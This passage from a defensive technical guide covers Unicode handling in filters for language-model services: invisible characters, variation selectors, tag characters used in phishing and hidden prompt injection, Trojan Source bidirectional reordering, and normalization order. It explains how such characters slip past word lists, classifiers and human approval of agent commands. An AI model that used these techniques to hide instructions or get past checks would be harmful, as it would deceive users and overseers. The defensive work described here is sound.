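| Tag characters | Identify the region in the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales |
| Soft hyphen (U+00AD) | Marks where a word may break at the end of a line |
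| Zero-width space (U+200B) | Marks word boundaries in scripts written without spaces, such as Thai and Khmer |
| Word joiner (U+2060) | Prevents a line break |
| Combining grapheme joiner (U+034F) | Keeps accents in a chosen order and affects sorting |

Directional controls also have the property, but they need different treatment, which the next section covers.

A filter should take its list of invisible characters from Unicode's file DerivedCoreProperties.txt. The list also includes unassigned code points that Unicode has reserved for future characters of this kind. Searching by the general category "format", which many libraries expose, misses variation selectors and the combining grapheme joiner because Unicode classes them as combining marks. It also catches some visible characters, such as the Arabic year sign (U+0601).

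None of the four normalization forms deletes these characters. NFKC_Casefold and the skeleton algorithm delete them, which is another reason not to pass their output to the model.

### What blanket removal damages

Davis and Suignard give three examples of words that need a joiner or non-joiner:

| Language | Code points | Meaning | Without the invisible character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | U+0646 U+0627 U+0645 U+0647 **U+200C** U+0627 U+06CC | a letter | The word means "names" |
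| Malayalam | U+0D26 U+0D43 U+0D15 U+0D4D **U+200C** U+0D38 U+0D3E U+0D15 U+0D4D U+0D37 U+0D3F | eyewitness | The spelling is incorrect |
| Sinhala | U+0DC1 U+0DCA **U+200D** U+0DBB U+0DD3 U+0020 U+0DBD U+0D82 U+0D9A U+0DCF | Sri Lanka | "Sri" takes an unacceptable shape |

The Persian case is the most serious for a language model. If a user asks for help with "a letter" and the gateway deletes the non-joiner, the model receives a request about "names". It may still recover the right meaning from the rest of the sentence, but the deletion makes the message harder to understand for no benefit. In the Sinhala example, deleting the ordinary space does less harm than deleting the invisible joiner, because the name stays legible without the space.

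Some emoji also depend on joiners. Without its joiner, the face with spiral eyes from the first section becomes two separate emoji, a face and a dizziness symbol.

The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* recommends that programs normally ignore joiners and non-joiners when searching, but it warns against "blind filtering" in scripts where they affect spelling. For example, if a filter deletes non-joiners from both a Persian word list and the message, an entry for "names" also matches "a letter". The filter can reduce such errors by finding candidates in the stripped copy and then comparing each one with the original text. If the only difference is a non-joiner in a permitted place, the filter should send the match to a slower check.

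### The context rules for joiners

The Unicode security standard offers a way to keep joiners only where they are likely to matter. It has three rules, written as patterns:

| Rule | Pattern | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | `$LJ $T* ZWNJ $T* $RJ` | A non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect |
| A2 | `$L $M* $V $M₁* ZWNJ $M₁* $L` | A non-joiner after a letter and a virama, with another letter following |
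| B | `$L $M* $V $M₁* ZWJ (?!$D)` | A joiner after a letter and a virama, unless a dependent vowel sign follows |

A virama is a sign that removes the vowel built into an Indian consonant, which often makes the consonant merge with the next one. In the patterns, ZWNJ and ZWJ are the non-joiner and the joiner, and an asterisk means "any number, including none". The other symbols are:

- `$LJ`: a letter that can connect to the one after it
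- `$RJ`: a letter that can connect to the one before it
- `$T`: a mark that does not interrupt such a connection
- `$L`: any letter
- `$V`: a virama
- `$M`: a nonspacing mark, such as an accent
- `$M₁`: a nonspacing mark whose combining class is not 0
- `$D`: a vowel sign that attaches to a consonant.

Each rule also requires the sequence to be in NFC and in a single script, apart from characters that scripts share.

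The Persian word passes A1, because its letter heh can connect to the next letter and alef can connect to the previous one. The Malayalam word passes A2, because its non-joiner comes between a virama and the letter sa. The Sinhala name passes B. A non-joiner in the middle of an English word fails both A1 and A2, because the Latin script has neither a virama nor the joining behaviour that A1 requires. The filter can therefore delete that non-joiner without changing the three words above.

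The tests cost little. Joiners are rare, so a program only has to run the patterns on messages that contain one.

Davis and Suignard wrote their rules for identifiers, so a message filter needs to change them slightly. It has to allow joiners in emoji sequences, which Unicode lists in a separate data file. Some harmless text will also fail the rules. Persian typists sometimes put a non-joiner after a letter that never connects to the next one, where it has no visible effect. A student asking about Arabic may use a joiner to show the connected form of a single letter, which the standard leaves out because it is rare in everyday writing. The filter should not block either message. Deleting the character does no harm in the first case but spoils the student's question.

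The rules also permit some joiners that have no visible effect. Tamil needs a joiner in only one sequence, so most of the joiners the rules allow in Tamil don't change how the text looks. The standard lets developers write stricter rules for such scripts. It also lets them permit a joiner before a virama, where common fonts usually show a difference. Since A1 accepts a non-joiner between almost any two connecting letters, it can't stop someone from splitting a Persian word in the wrong place. The word list therefore still needs its stripped copy.

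Operators should not filter messages using Unicode's list of permitted identifier characters. Unicode 15.0 removed the zero-width joiner and zero-width non-joiner from that list, so the filter would reject correctly spelled Persian.

### Variation selectors and the Unicode 18.0 guidance

A variation selector indicates which form of the preceding character to display. One selector is for the colourful emoji version of ‼ and another is for the plain text version. Others distinguish forms of a Chinese character or a mathematical symbol, and Mongolian has its own selectors.

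Deleting the variation selector after an emoji rarely changes what a message means, but deleting one after a Chinese character can matter more. Unicode defines 1,002 variation sequences, one for each duplicate Chinese character that NFC replaces, so that the exact form of a name can survive normalization. If a gateway then deletes the selectors, that form is lost, and a service that drafts letters may print the name in the wrong form.

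A selector has a defined effect only in pairs listed in StandardizedVariants.txt, emoji-variation-sequences.txt or the Ideographic Variation Database. Developers cannot define their own pairs, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences*. A filter can keep a selector if its pair is listed and delete it otherwise. The filter needs current data because new versions of Unicode add pairs. In the beta of version 18.0, the Unicode Consortium listed 17 new pairs for Chinese strokes and 10 for mathematical symbols and a script z.

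Until version 18.0, the Unicode Consortium's general advice was to keep invalid variation selectors invisible. Its *Display of Unsupported Characters* recommends that fonts for systems that do not handle these characters give them an invisible, zero-width glyph. This is convenient when an old program displays a new emoji, but a long run of selectors can also go unnoticed in a message.

In September 2026, the Unicode Consortium announced that Version 18.0 has clearer rules about which uses of variation selectors conform to the standard, and recommended that software make non-conformant uses visible. Its stated reason was research showing that sequences of invisible selectors "can be used to attack modern AI applications". The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, has also reported that malicious extensions for a code editor abuse these selectors.

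The change grew out of a proposal by Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*. The proposal defines a variation sequence as exactly two characters, a suitable base character followed by one selector. The base must be a graphic character that normalization doesn't decompose, reorder or merge into the character before it. For example, é doesn't qualify, because NFD would split it into e and an accent, leaving the selector after the accent. If two selectors follow a letter, only the first belongs to a sequence. The second is misplaced, as is a selector at the start of a text or after a line break.

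Freytag and colleagues also extended the idea to other default-ignorable characters. Their proposal counts a character as misplaced if it is:

- a variation selector outside a variation sequence
- a tag character outside a valid flag or other emoji tag sequence
- in almost all cases, a repeat of the character just before it, such as a second joiner in a row (tag characters are exempt)
- a Korean filler with no other Korean character next to it
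- a musical or shorthand control away from the symbols it controls
- a combining grapheme joiner that is not between letters or combining marks
- unassigned or deprecated.

Software should then show the misplaced character as a missing glyph, usually a box. The announcement of version 18.0 mentions only variation selectors, and the proposal left the final wording to the standard's editors. A developer who wants to claim conformance should work from sections 3.6, 5.20 and 23.4 of the published text.

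This guidance concerns display, so a tokenizer receives the same code points whether a font draws them as boxes or leaves them invisible. The list is still useful as a test inside a filter, which can check most of the conditions from Unicode's data files without understanding the message.

The list would not be a complete test because it omits a single soft hyphen, zero-width space or non-joiner in an English word, as well as a lone variation selector after an ordinary letter. The proposal treats the letter and selector as an unassigned pair and leaves the selector invisible, because a later version of Unicode might give the pair a meaning. A filter also needs the three lists of assigned pairs and the joiner rules.

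### Tag characters and the Microsoft study

Unicode introduced tag characters to label the language of a text. That scheme proved complicated and unnecessary, so the Consortium deprecated it and later reused the characters for flag emoji. The emoji for the flag of Wales consists of a black flag followed by a short run of tag characters that identifies the region.

If a gateway deletes every tag character, the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales all become the same black flag, and the model can't tell which one the user sent. Tag characters have no other current use in ordinary text, so finding them outside these emoji is a much stronger warning sign than finding a joiner.

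In September 2026, Microsoft published a study showing how useful tag characters can be for detecting prompt injection by email, in which a sender hides instructions that a person can't see but an AI assistant may read and follow. Its researchers wrote a hunting rule, a search of mail data for suspicious messages, that looked for these characters.

The first version flagged any message with a character from the tag range, so it repeatedly flagged legitimate messages that contained one of the three flags. After the team excluded these, most of the remaining hits were also harmless. They came from mail security systems, mailbox providers, and researchers who were testing or forwarding examples. These hits gave the team a baseline for spotting sudden increases.

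The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily matches peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. Weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80% by late March, and it dropped sharply again after 15 May. Almost no messages arrived at weekends, which suggested scheduled bulk mailing.

The researchers read a sample of the messages and found phishing mail that offered business loans and credit lines. They found no hidden instructions. The senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding", apparently so that a filter searching for the word would miss it while recipients could still read it. The character could also disrupt a machine-learning classifier, whose tokenizer might split the word into "fun", an unfamiliar character and "ding".

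About 96% of the hits came from finance-themed sender domains. The researchers counted 148 of these domains on the first day. Most of the mail passed through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested its moderation system, and that the system gives messages the same verdict with or without invisible characters and treats heavy use of them as suspicious.

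The trick seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's own filters. Layers that did not depend on the tag characters, such as sender and link reputation, authentication checks and spam classifiers, flagged more than 99% of the messages. Microsoft can also read the text from an image of the message (covered in a later section). If the 99% held on the busiest day, fewer than 24,000 messages would have escaped those layers, and the filters may have caught some of these by detecting the tag characters.

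A prompt filter may not have the same safety margin, because many of the layers that caught this mail check where a message came from, and a chat service often has only the text and an account. The study doesn't report how well a text classifier would have done alone, or whether the split words got any mail past other companies' filters. The hits show that someone used the method on a large scale for about three months. The wider campaign began before that period and continued after it without tag characters, so a rule that looked only for those characters would have stopped detecting the senders.

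Microsoft's main advice is to "normalize before you match", which means deleting or replacing invisible characters before searching for keywords. It recommends doing the same before an AI assistant reads email. This is sound for keyword searches, but deleting every invisible character from the assistant's copy would cause the damage described above in Persian and Sinhala, so the context rules are a better choice there. If mail programs had adopted Freytag and colleagues' full list, recipients would also have seen a box in the middle of "funding".

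### Soft hyphens, spaces and other format characters

Soft hyphens are the easiest invisible characters to handle. "Therapist" with a soft hyphen in the middle normally looks like "therapist", and the hyphen appears only if the line breaks there. Deleting it removes a typesetting hint but doesn't change the meaning. Web pages and e-books can contain many soft hyphens, so finding many in pasted text is only weak evidence that someone is trying to evade a filter.

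Word joiners can also be removed, because they only prevent line breaks. The byte order mark (U+FEFF) has the same effect when it appears inside a text. At the start of a UTF-8 file, it is only a signature, and the Unicode Consortium advises software to discard it there.

How to handle zero-width spaces depends on the script. In English they have little use inside a word, so a filter can delete them. In Khmer or Thai they may be the only marks between words, and deleting them forces the next program to work out the word boundaries again. The text passed to the model should keep them in these scripts. A word-list filter can delete them from its own copy and search for each entry anywhere in the text, though some matches will run across two words.

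Deleting a combining grapheme joiner after normalizing can leave text unnormalized. For example, the joiner can hold two Hebrew vowel points in an order that normalization would otherwise reverse, and deleting it leaves them in that order. Likewise, deleting a joiner between an e and a combining acute accent brings the two together without merging them into é. The program should delete before normalizing, or normalize again at the end, as the skeleton algorithm does.

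Annotation characters (U+FFF9 to U+FFFB) separate a piece of text from a note about it, such as a pronunciation guide. If a program removes only these separators, the note runs into the main text. The Unicode Consortium warns that the result can be unreadable or have the opposite meaning. A program should either keep both the separators and the note or remove them together. A filter that removes only default-ignorable characters will leave these separators in place.

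### Choosing a response

For most services, a reasonable starting point is to treat the model's text cautiously and the word list's copy more aggressively:

| Characters | Text for the model and for classifiers | Copy for the word list | Worth flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joiners | Keep where the context rules or the emoji data permit them | Delete, then check matches against the original | Several in a row |
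| Variation selectors | Keep in listed pairs | Delete | Selectors without a base, or several in a row |
| Tag characters | Keep in complete flags | Delete | Any other use |
| Soft hyphens, word joiners | Delete | Delete | Unusual numbers inside short words |
| Zero-width spaces | Keep in scripts that need them | Delete | Repeated use inside Latin words |
| Combining grapheme joiner | Keep between letters or marks | Delete, then normalize | Use anywhere else |

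As with any other cleaning step, the classifier and the model should get the same text. The service should count and log the suspicious characters before deleting them, because nobody can tell afterwards that they were there.

**Making invisible characters visible** works best for human readers. Labels such as [U+200C], like those suggested earlier for look-alike letters, would let a moderator see why a word list missed a word. The Unicode Consortium describes a similar "Show Hidden" mode for software. Adding these labels to the model's input would break up ordinary Persian words, so they make sense there only for characters the filter would otherwise delete.

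Replacing invisible characters with visible labels would help programmers, among others. Suppose a developer pastes two strings that look identical and asks why a program treats them as different. If the gateway silently deletes a zero-width space from one, the model receives two equal strings and can't find the fault. If the gateway replaced the space with a label, the model could answer the question.

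**Rejecting the input** suits tool names, account names and other identifiers, where the user can choose another name. It is harsh for a chat message, because the user may have pasted the character without knowing it and can't see what to remove. If a service rejects such messages, the error should give the character's position and offer to send the text without it. A long run of misplaced tag characters or selectors justifies a stricter response than one stray joiner, since hardly anyone produces one by accident.

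### Effects on watermarks

Some invisible characters are inserted to record where a text came from. Freytag and colleagues say that outside specifications were proposing to carry metadata in variation selectors, relying on software not to display them. These proposals led the Unicode Consortium's technical committee to clarify the rules. According to its minutes, the committee discussed such metadata at length, including concerns about fragility, security and conformance.

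Any step that deletes misplaced variation selectors also erases a watermark made of them, and so does NFKC_Casefold. When a user pastes a marked article into a chat service, the model may therefore receive it without the mark. If the service adds such a mark to its own answers, a later cleaning step will remove it too. A watermark that depends on word choice would survive because these steps leave the words the same.

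Watermarks also cause false alarms, because a filter that flags long runs of selectors can't distinguish a record of origin from hostile content by count alone. Under the new guidance, software may also display a watermarked article with boxes scattered through it.

An operator who needs these marks should read them before the cleaning step and store the result separately from the text. The filter can then delete the characters as usual. A missing mark is weak evidence of whether an AI wrote the text, because many ordinary programs could have removed it.

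## Handling text displayed out of its stored order

Directional controls are also invisible, but they change the display order of the text around them. A person and a program can therefore read the same message in different orders.

Unicode stores text in logical order, which is roughly the order people type it and read it aloud. English appears on screen in the same order, from left to right. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so the first stored letter appears on the right. Numbers and English names within Hebrew or Arabic text still run from left to right, so software can't display a line correctly just by reversing it.

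### How the bidirectional algorithm works

The Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm works out the display order. Every character has a direction type in Unicode's data. Letters have a fixed direction, while digits, spaces and most punctuation depend partly on their neighbours. In the version that the Unicode Consortium (2026) published for Unicode 18.0, the main steps are:

1. Split the text into paragraphs. The first letter with a fixed direction sets the direction of each paragraph, unless the application has already set it.
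2. Apply any directional controls.
3. Settle the direction of digits, spaces and punctuation. A space between two Hebrew words runs right to left, and a space between a Hebrew and an English word follows the paragraph.
4. Give each character a level. Even levels run left to right and odd levels right to left. In an English paragraph, English has level 0, Hebrew level 1, and a number after a Hebrew word level 2.
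5. On each line, reverse every run of characters at the highest level. Then reverse every run at the next level or higher, and continue down to the lowest odd level.

In this example, capitals stand for Hebrew letters, a convention the Consortium also uses:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Stored order | `see ROOM 12 now` |
| Levels | `000011111220000` |
| After reversing level 2 | `see ROOM 21 now` |
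| After reversing levels 1 and 2 | `see 12 MOOR now` |

The algorithm reverses the number twice, so its digits appear in the correct order. A Hebrew reader starts at the right of "12 MOOR" and reads the word, then the number.

Converting a message to NFKC can change the order in which its characters are displayed, because the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm can order compatibility-equivalent texts differently. A moderator who sees the NFKC version may therefore see the text in a different order from the original.

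### Marks, embeddings, overrides and isolates

The algorithm sometimes guesses wrong, for example when a Hebrew sentence ends with an English name and an exclamation mark. Unicode has twelve controls for such cases:

| Group | Characters | Effect | Closed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | LRM (U+200E), RLM (U+200F), ALM (U+061C) | Act like one invisible letter with a fixed direction | Nothing |
| Embeddings | LRE (U+202A), RLE (U+202B) | Set the main direction of a passage | PDF (U+202C) |
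| Overrides | LRO (U+202D), RLO (U+202E) | Force all characters in a passage into one direction | PDF (U+202C) |
| Isolates | LRI (U+2066), RLI (U+2067), FSI (U+2068) | Set the direction of a passage and separate it from its surroundings | PDI (U+2069) |

Inside an embedding, English words still run left to right and Hebrew words right to left. The embedding changes the order in which the English and Hebrew pieces appear, and it can also affect the order of text outside it. An override ignores the letters' own directions, so it can display English letters in reverse. The Consortium lists part numbers that mix English, digits and Hebrew as a legitimate use of overrides, but advises avoiding them wherever possible because of the security risk.

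Unicode 6.3 introduced isolates after embeddings proved to disturb the surrounding text too much. Text inside an isolate and text outside it can't affect each other's order. A First Strong Isolate (FSI) takes its direction from the first strongly directional letter inside it, which helps when a program inserts a name without knowing its language.

An opening directional control stays in force until a closing control or the end of the paragraph. If a cleaning step deletes only the closing control, it can rearrange the rest of the paragraph on screen, so it should delete both or neither.

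Directional controls also appear in innocent messages. Web pages normally set text direction through HTML, and the Unicode Consortium recommends that software insert the equivalent controls when it converts such text to plain text. A Hebrew speaker who copies text from a web page and pastes it into a message may therefore send isolates without knowing it.

### The direction-aware skeleton

The skeleton described earlier is used to compare look-alike strings. If a string contains right-to-left letters, the program must first put it into display order, because two strings can look alike on screen even when their characters are stored in different orders. Davis and Suignard define the function bidiSkeleton(d, X), where X is the string and d is the paragraph direction, which can be left to right, right to left, or taken from the first suitable letter.

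Their example uses two short strings in a left-to-right paragraph. One begins with a Latin A, the other with a Greek capital alpha. Both contain the Hebrew letter shin with a dot, but the dots are different characters:

| Step | String 1 | String 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored order | A, 1, <, shin, sin dot | alpha, shin, holam dot, >, 1 |
| Reorder for display | A, 1, <, sin dot, shin | alpha, 1, >, holam dot, shin |
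| Move marks after their letters | A, 1, <, shin, sin dot | alpha, 1, >, shin, holam dot |
| Swap mirrored characters | unchanged | alpha, 1, <, shin, holam dot |
| Compute the ordinary skeleton | A, l, <, shin, dot above | A, l, <, shin, dot above |

The > in the second string becomes < because it is in right-to-left text, where software mirrors brackets and similar signs. The results match, so the strings are confusable in a left-to-right paragraph. Without the reordering, the skeletons would differ and the program would not detect the resemblance. In a right-to-left paragraph the strings look different, because the A and the 1 are next to each other in one and at opposite ends in the other.

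Because the full function takes longer to compute, Davis and Suignard offer a shortcut for left-to-right paragraphs. If the string contains no right-to-left letters or marks, the program can use the ordinary skeleton. The shortcut is safe for identifiers that can't contain directional controls. For other text, the program should also confirm that the string contains no embeddings, overrides or isolates, since an override can reverse Latin letters too.

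The direction-aware skeleton suits names that people compare by eye, such as account names and tool names. A word-list filter on a language model's input should search the text in its stored order instead, because the model receives it in that order.

### The Trojan Source disclosure

*Trojan Source*, a 2021 paper by Boucher and Anderson at the University of Cambridge, showed that directional controls could rearrange a whole line of program code on screen. The controls can be placed inside comments (notes for human readers) and strings (pieces of text the program uses), where most programming languages allow any character. A reviewer then sees the code in one order while the compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, reads it in another.

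The technique worked in all twelve languages tested, including C, Java, Python and Rust. Only the compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, had any protection. It rejected embeddings and overrides but not isolates, so the technique still worked. A filter with an old list of controls could also miss isolates.

The researchers contacted nineteen companies and organisations, starting on 25 July 2021, and kept the problem secret for 99 days. Nine eventually committed to a fix. The public vulnerability record describes the problem as a flaw in the Unicode algorithm and rates its severity 8.3 out of 10, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-42574* (2021). The Unicode Consortium disagreed with that description and attributed the problem to the nature of international text. In a note reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2021-42574*, the Consortium points out that the algorithm already lets applications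 adapt the display of program code.

Before publication, GitHub searched more than a billion code changes for controls that a comment or string left open. It found 7,444 matches, 98.8% of which were false positives. Some came from software that put an embedding character in front of file paths, and others from badly formed strings in right-to-left languages. The test matched fewer than one change in 130,000, so reviewers would still have had few false alarms to deal with. A chat service with many Arabic or Hebrew users should expect more false alarms.

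### How compilers and code-hosting sites responded

| Tool | What it checks | Response | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust, from version 1.56.1 | Embeddings, overrides, isolates and their closing characters, in strings and comments | Error | Marks and escapes |
| GCC 12, default setting | Controls not properly closed within a string or comment | Warning | Closed pairs, marks and escapes |
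| Clang | Directional controls, through the separate tool clang-tidy | A report, if the developer runs the tool | Everything, if the developer doesn't |
| GitHub | Directional controls in displayed code | Warning banner and visible code points | Everything, because it only warns |
| Bitbucket | Directional controls in displayed code | Visible code points | Everything |
| GitLab | Directional controls and possible look-alike letters | Visible markings | Everything |

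An escape represents a character as a code in ordinary characters, which a reviewer can see. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021) recommends escapes for legitimate uses, and the compiler's error message includes the right one. Escapes work in strings but have no effect on how comments are displayed, so a programmer who needs an isolate in a Hebrew comment has to switch the check off. The burden seems small, since only five of all the packages ever published in Rust's public collection contained these characters, none of them maliciously.

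GCC, a compiler for C and C++, is more tolerant. GCC's *libcpp* describes three warning settings: `unpaired`, the default; `any`, which reports every directional control; and `none`. An early version also warned about escapes and flagged legitimate code in the office software LibreOffice. According to GCC's *-Wbidi-chars should not warn about UCNs*, the developers dropped those warnings from the default because they knew of no editor that displays an escape as the character it stands for. Programmers can still turn them on.

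GCC's warnings about reordered text could mislead because they at first printed the code still out of order. David Malcolm, who developed the check with Marek Polacek, had trouble understanding its output for this reason, corbet (2022) reported in *Malcolm* on the news site LWN. GCC 12 now shows the control characters as codes in these warnings. Rust's patch, which Wilk (2021) quotes in *Re*, removes them from code it prints in a terminal. Safety filter logs should handle these characters just as carefully, or a moderator may misread a flagged message.

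Clang's developers left the check for bidirectional control characters out of the compiler because it would slow compilation. Java's developers made no change and said code editors should handle the problem. Boucher and Anderson argue that compilers should check anyway, since a compiler warning protects everyone who uses the language. They would allow control characters whose effect is closed within the same string or comment, and claim that these can't change the apparent order of the code outside it.

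GCC's default setting, which warns about unclosed bidirectional controls, is a reasonable compromise, but it can't guarantee that a reviewer sees code in the order the compiler reads it. An embedding can affect the text around it even when it is closed, and a directional mark doesn't trigger the warning because it needs no closing character. Ordinary Hebrew letters can also make code appear in the wrong order without any control characters.

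### Unicode Technical Standard 55

The Unicode Consortium responded with its own standard, *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), first drafted in January 2023. It advises against banning directional controls and concentrates on how editors display code.

An editor that follows the standard splits each line into atoms, the pieces whose order matters to the programming language. A variable name and the contents of a one-line string are each one atom, and the quotation marks around the string are separate atoms. The editor keeps the atoms in a fixed order and applies the bidirectional algorithm only inside each one, so a Hebrew string can't change places with the code next to it. Visual Studio Code has worked largely this way since version 1.66.

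Many programs, including terminals and email clients, display code without parsing it. For these, the standard describes a conversion that adds a left-to-right mark (LRM) where right-to-left text might change the display order of what follows. The conversion also closes any embedding or isolate left open in a block comment. It reports an error for one left open in a string, because adding a character there would change the program. The project can run this conversion on all its code before review.

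The standard recommends two further warnings:

- **Effects that cross atoms.** A tool may warn when an embedding, override or isolate affects text beyond the atom that contains it. Controls that stay within a Hebrew comment pass.
- **False comment endings.** A tool should warn if the direction-aware skeleton of a block comment's contents includes the skeleton of the sign that ends the comment. The same test on strings would flag too many harmless curly quotation marks.

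Text editors should also be able to show directional controls without cancelling their effect. Under the standard, abbreviations such as RLO are preferable to code point numbers, which few people can read. Forcing every character into left-to-right order can also mislead readers. In the Consortium's example, an Arabic string displayed this way seems to read "welcome", with badly joined letters, but actually reads "forbidden father". A moderator's screen should therefore show the text as normally displayed, with the controls marked, and offer the stored code points separately.

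### What changes with a language model

A language model's tokenizer and a typical text filter both process characters in stored order, without running the bidirectional algorithm, so the same message has the same order in both. A bidirectional control character inside a word can still prevent a filter match, as any other invisible character can. The mismatch is mainly between the stored order the model works with and the displayed order a person sees when reviewing its input or output.

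*Trojan Source* described code that a human reviewer sees in a different order from the one the compiler receives. A language model receives the same order as the compiler, so it could be a useful second reviewer. It might still overlook the problem or fail to mention it, so a simple search for the bidirectional control characters is more dependable.

The risk is greatest where a person's approval is the last safeguard. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), which examines coding agents, warns that someone who approves a command with administrator rights may approve something other than what the screen shows. The warning rests on Boucher and Anderson's results, which included shell scripts, so it is plausible even without a reported incident. An agent's approval window should reject commands that contain unescaped embeddings, overrides or isolates, because commands rarely need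 them.

Unlike input filters, output filters check text meant for a user, who reads it in display order. A filter that judges only the stored order may therefore approve something other than what the user sees. An output filter can check for overrides and, when it finds one, compute the display order and classify that version as well.

### What a code assistant should flag

A code assistant should check typed messages, uploaded files and text that its tools fetch. It should also check its own output, since the model may copy controls from a file it edits and most software preserves them when someone copies and pastes. The following rules combine GCC's tolerance for closed pairs with the Consortium's advice:

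| What the check finds in code | Response |
|---|---|
| An override | Flag |
| An embedding or isolate still open at the end of a string or comment | Flag |
| An embedding or isolate that closes within the same string or comment | Let through |
| Any embedding or isolate outside strings and comments | Flag |
| An RLM or ALM outside strings and comments | Flag |
| An LRM outside strings and comments | Let through, since the standard's conversion adds it |
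| A mark in a string or comment with right-to-left letters | Let through |
| A mark in a string without right-to-left letters | Flag and suggest an escape |
| An escaped control | Let through |

Applying these rules requires a program that can recognise strings and comments in the programming language. Without one, the assistant can flag the nine characters on Rust's list wherever they appear, though this will cause some false alarms in Hebrew and Arabic comments. In either case, the assistant should show the user the line with the control characters marked and leave the file unchanged until the user decides.

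Ordinary prose needs a less strict rule. The filter can delete all directional controls from the copy it checks against the word list, because they don't change the words. The model and any classifier should receive the directional marks and the closed embeddings and isolates, so that a quoted Arabic sentence still displays properly in the answer. The service should log overrides and, if a moderator will read the message, label them visibly. It should also isolate the displayed message from the rest of the moderator's page, for example with HTML's `<bdi>` element, so that a control in the message can't rearrange the username or the filter's verdict beside it.

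## Deciding where in the pipeline to normalize

A cleaning step that works perfectly can still leave a normalization gap if the service runs it at the wrong time or on the wrong copy of a message. Security engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, and their rule is to put text in its final form before checking it.

### Checking after the last change

*CWE-180*, a 2006 entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, covers programs that check a text before converting it to its standard form. In its example, a Java program accepts any file path that starts with `/safe_dir/`. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the program ends up at the top of the disk. To fix this, the program has to work out the real path first and then check that.

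*IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them*, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, applies the rule to Unicode. Its example of a faulty program searches a text for angle brackets, finds none, and then applies NFKC, which turns two small-form brackets into ordinary ones.

Deleting characters after a check is just as risky. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* (Technical Report 36) describes a gateway that blocks the word "delete" but lets "deXlete" through, where X stands for a code point reserved for internal use. A later program silently drops the X, leaving "delete". The Consortium stopped maintaining the report in 2014 and warns that parts of it may conflict with newer standards, but the warning about deletion doesn't depend on the Unicode version, and SEI still bases a coding rule on it.

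MITRE's *CWE-179* groups both mistakes and predicts that they will become more common as more developers add protective steps. A team that adds a step to strip invisible characters after an existing filter would be making one of them.

When a program can't interpret a character, the Unicode Consortium and SEI prefer replacing it with U+FFFD, the standard replacement character, to deleting it. U+FFFD has no meaning in programming languages, so a damaged command normally fails to run. A language model, however, may well recognize a word with a U+FFFD in the middle. The filter should therefore drop these characters from the copy it checks against the word list, but the model's text should keep them.

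The rule also has to be applied more loosely to language models. MITRE assumes that a program has one internal form for its input, but a model works with token IDs that a filter with a different vocabulary can't use. In practice, the filter should check the text just before it is converted to tokens, after any cleaning the tokenizer applies. The filter can still be wrong, because a model can interpret many spellings that no cleaning step merges.

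### Three designs compared

The service can send one cleaned text to both the filter and the model, give the filter its own heavily folded copy, or check both the original and the cleaned text. These designs differ in how they handle variants that the filter misses and originals that reach the model unchecked.

| | One shared text | Folded copy for the filter | Both texts side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
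| Filter checks | The cleaned text | The folded copy | The original and the cleaned text |
| Model receives | The cleaned text | The original | Either one |
| Missed variants | Fewer, as far as the cleaning goes | Far fewer, because folding can remove more | Fewer, as far as the cleaning goes |
| Unchecked originals | None | All, unless another filter reads the original | None |
| Cost to users | They lose whatever the cleaning removes | False matches | More false alarms and some delay |
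| Typical failure | A later step changes the text again | The folded copy ends up in the prompt | A variant unknown to the cleaner produces no difference |

**One shared text** is the easiest design to audit, because a program can confirm that the filter and the model received the same characters. It works only with light cleaning, because NFKC would damage numbers in the model's text too. Light cleaning leaves decorative letters and look-alikes in place, so the filter must still handle them. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) confirms that a fixed cleaner also misses patterns its developers didn't anticipate.

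**Searching a folded copy** avoids that damage because the filter discards the copy afterward. The documentation of translit, a Python library for converting text between alphabets, recommends this design for word lists and warns against using the folded text as a prompt. Its folding turns Москва (Moscow) into "mocĸвa", a mixture of two alphabets. Unlike a full Unicode skeleton, it doesn't change digits, so names such as "gpt-4o" stay intact.

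The service can flag text when the word list matches something in the folded copy, but it can't approve text just because nothing matched. The lack of a match shows only that the listed words are absent from that copy, so a classifier still has to assess the text that the model will receive.

translit's documentation also advises against converting text on its way to a multilingual model, partly because modern tokenizers already apply NFC or NFKC. The advice is good, but the reason is unreliable, because many tokenizers don't normalize, as Altıntaş and colleagues found.

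**Checking both texts** lets the model keep the original while the filter also judges a strongly cleaned version, and the service acts on the stricter verdict. If the filter wrongly flags a share p of harmless originals, a share q of their cleaned versions, and a share b of messages in both forms, the combined false-alarm rate is

p + q − b

If p and q are both 1%, the result is between 1% and 2%. Running the second check only when the cleaning changed the text saves most of the extra computation.

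The filter can wrongly block far more harmless requests when the second text gives it new information. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) gave text-only guard models the content of images they could not read. With one target model, LlamaGuard-3 caught 51.3 percentage points more of the attacks and blocked 8.7 points more of the harmless requests. WildGuard caught 61.0 points more of the attacks but also blocked 50.3 points more of the harmless requests, which would make it unusable in most services. These figures are for images and don't transfer to Unicode variants, but they are a good reason to test this design with the actual guard model.

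The difference between the two texts is also a signal. The service should ignore changes made by NFC, because composing the accents in a Vietnamese message changes many characters and means nothing. It should count what remains, such as misplaced tag characters or words that mix scripts. A high count should only send the message to a slower check, since some people write whole posts in decorative letters.

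For an ordinary chat service, it works best to send the same lightly cleaned text to the classifiers and the model, check a folded copy against the word list, and run the classifiers again on the NFKC version when it differs from the cleaned text.

### An order of steps

1. **Save the original and its source.** Later steps destroy information that an auditor may need.
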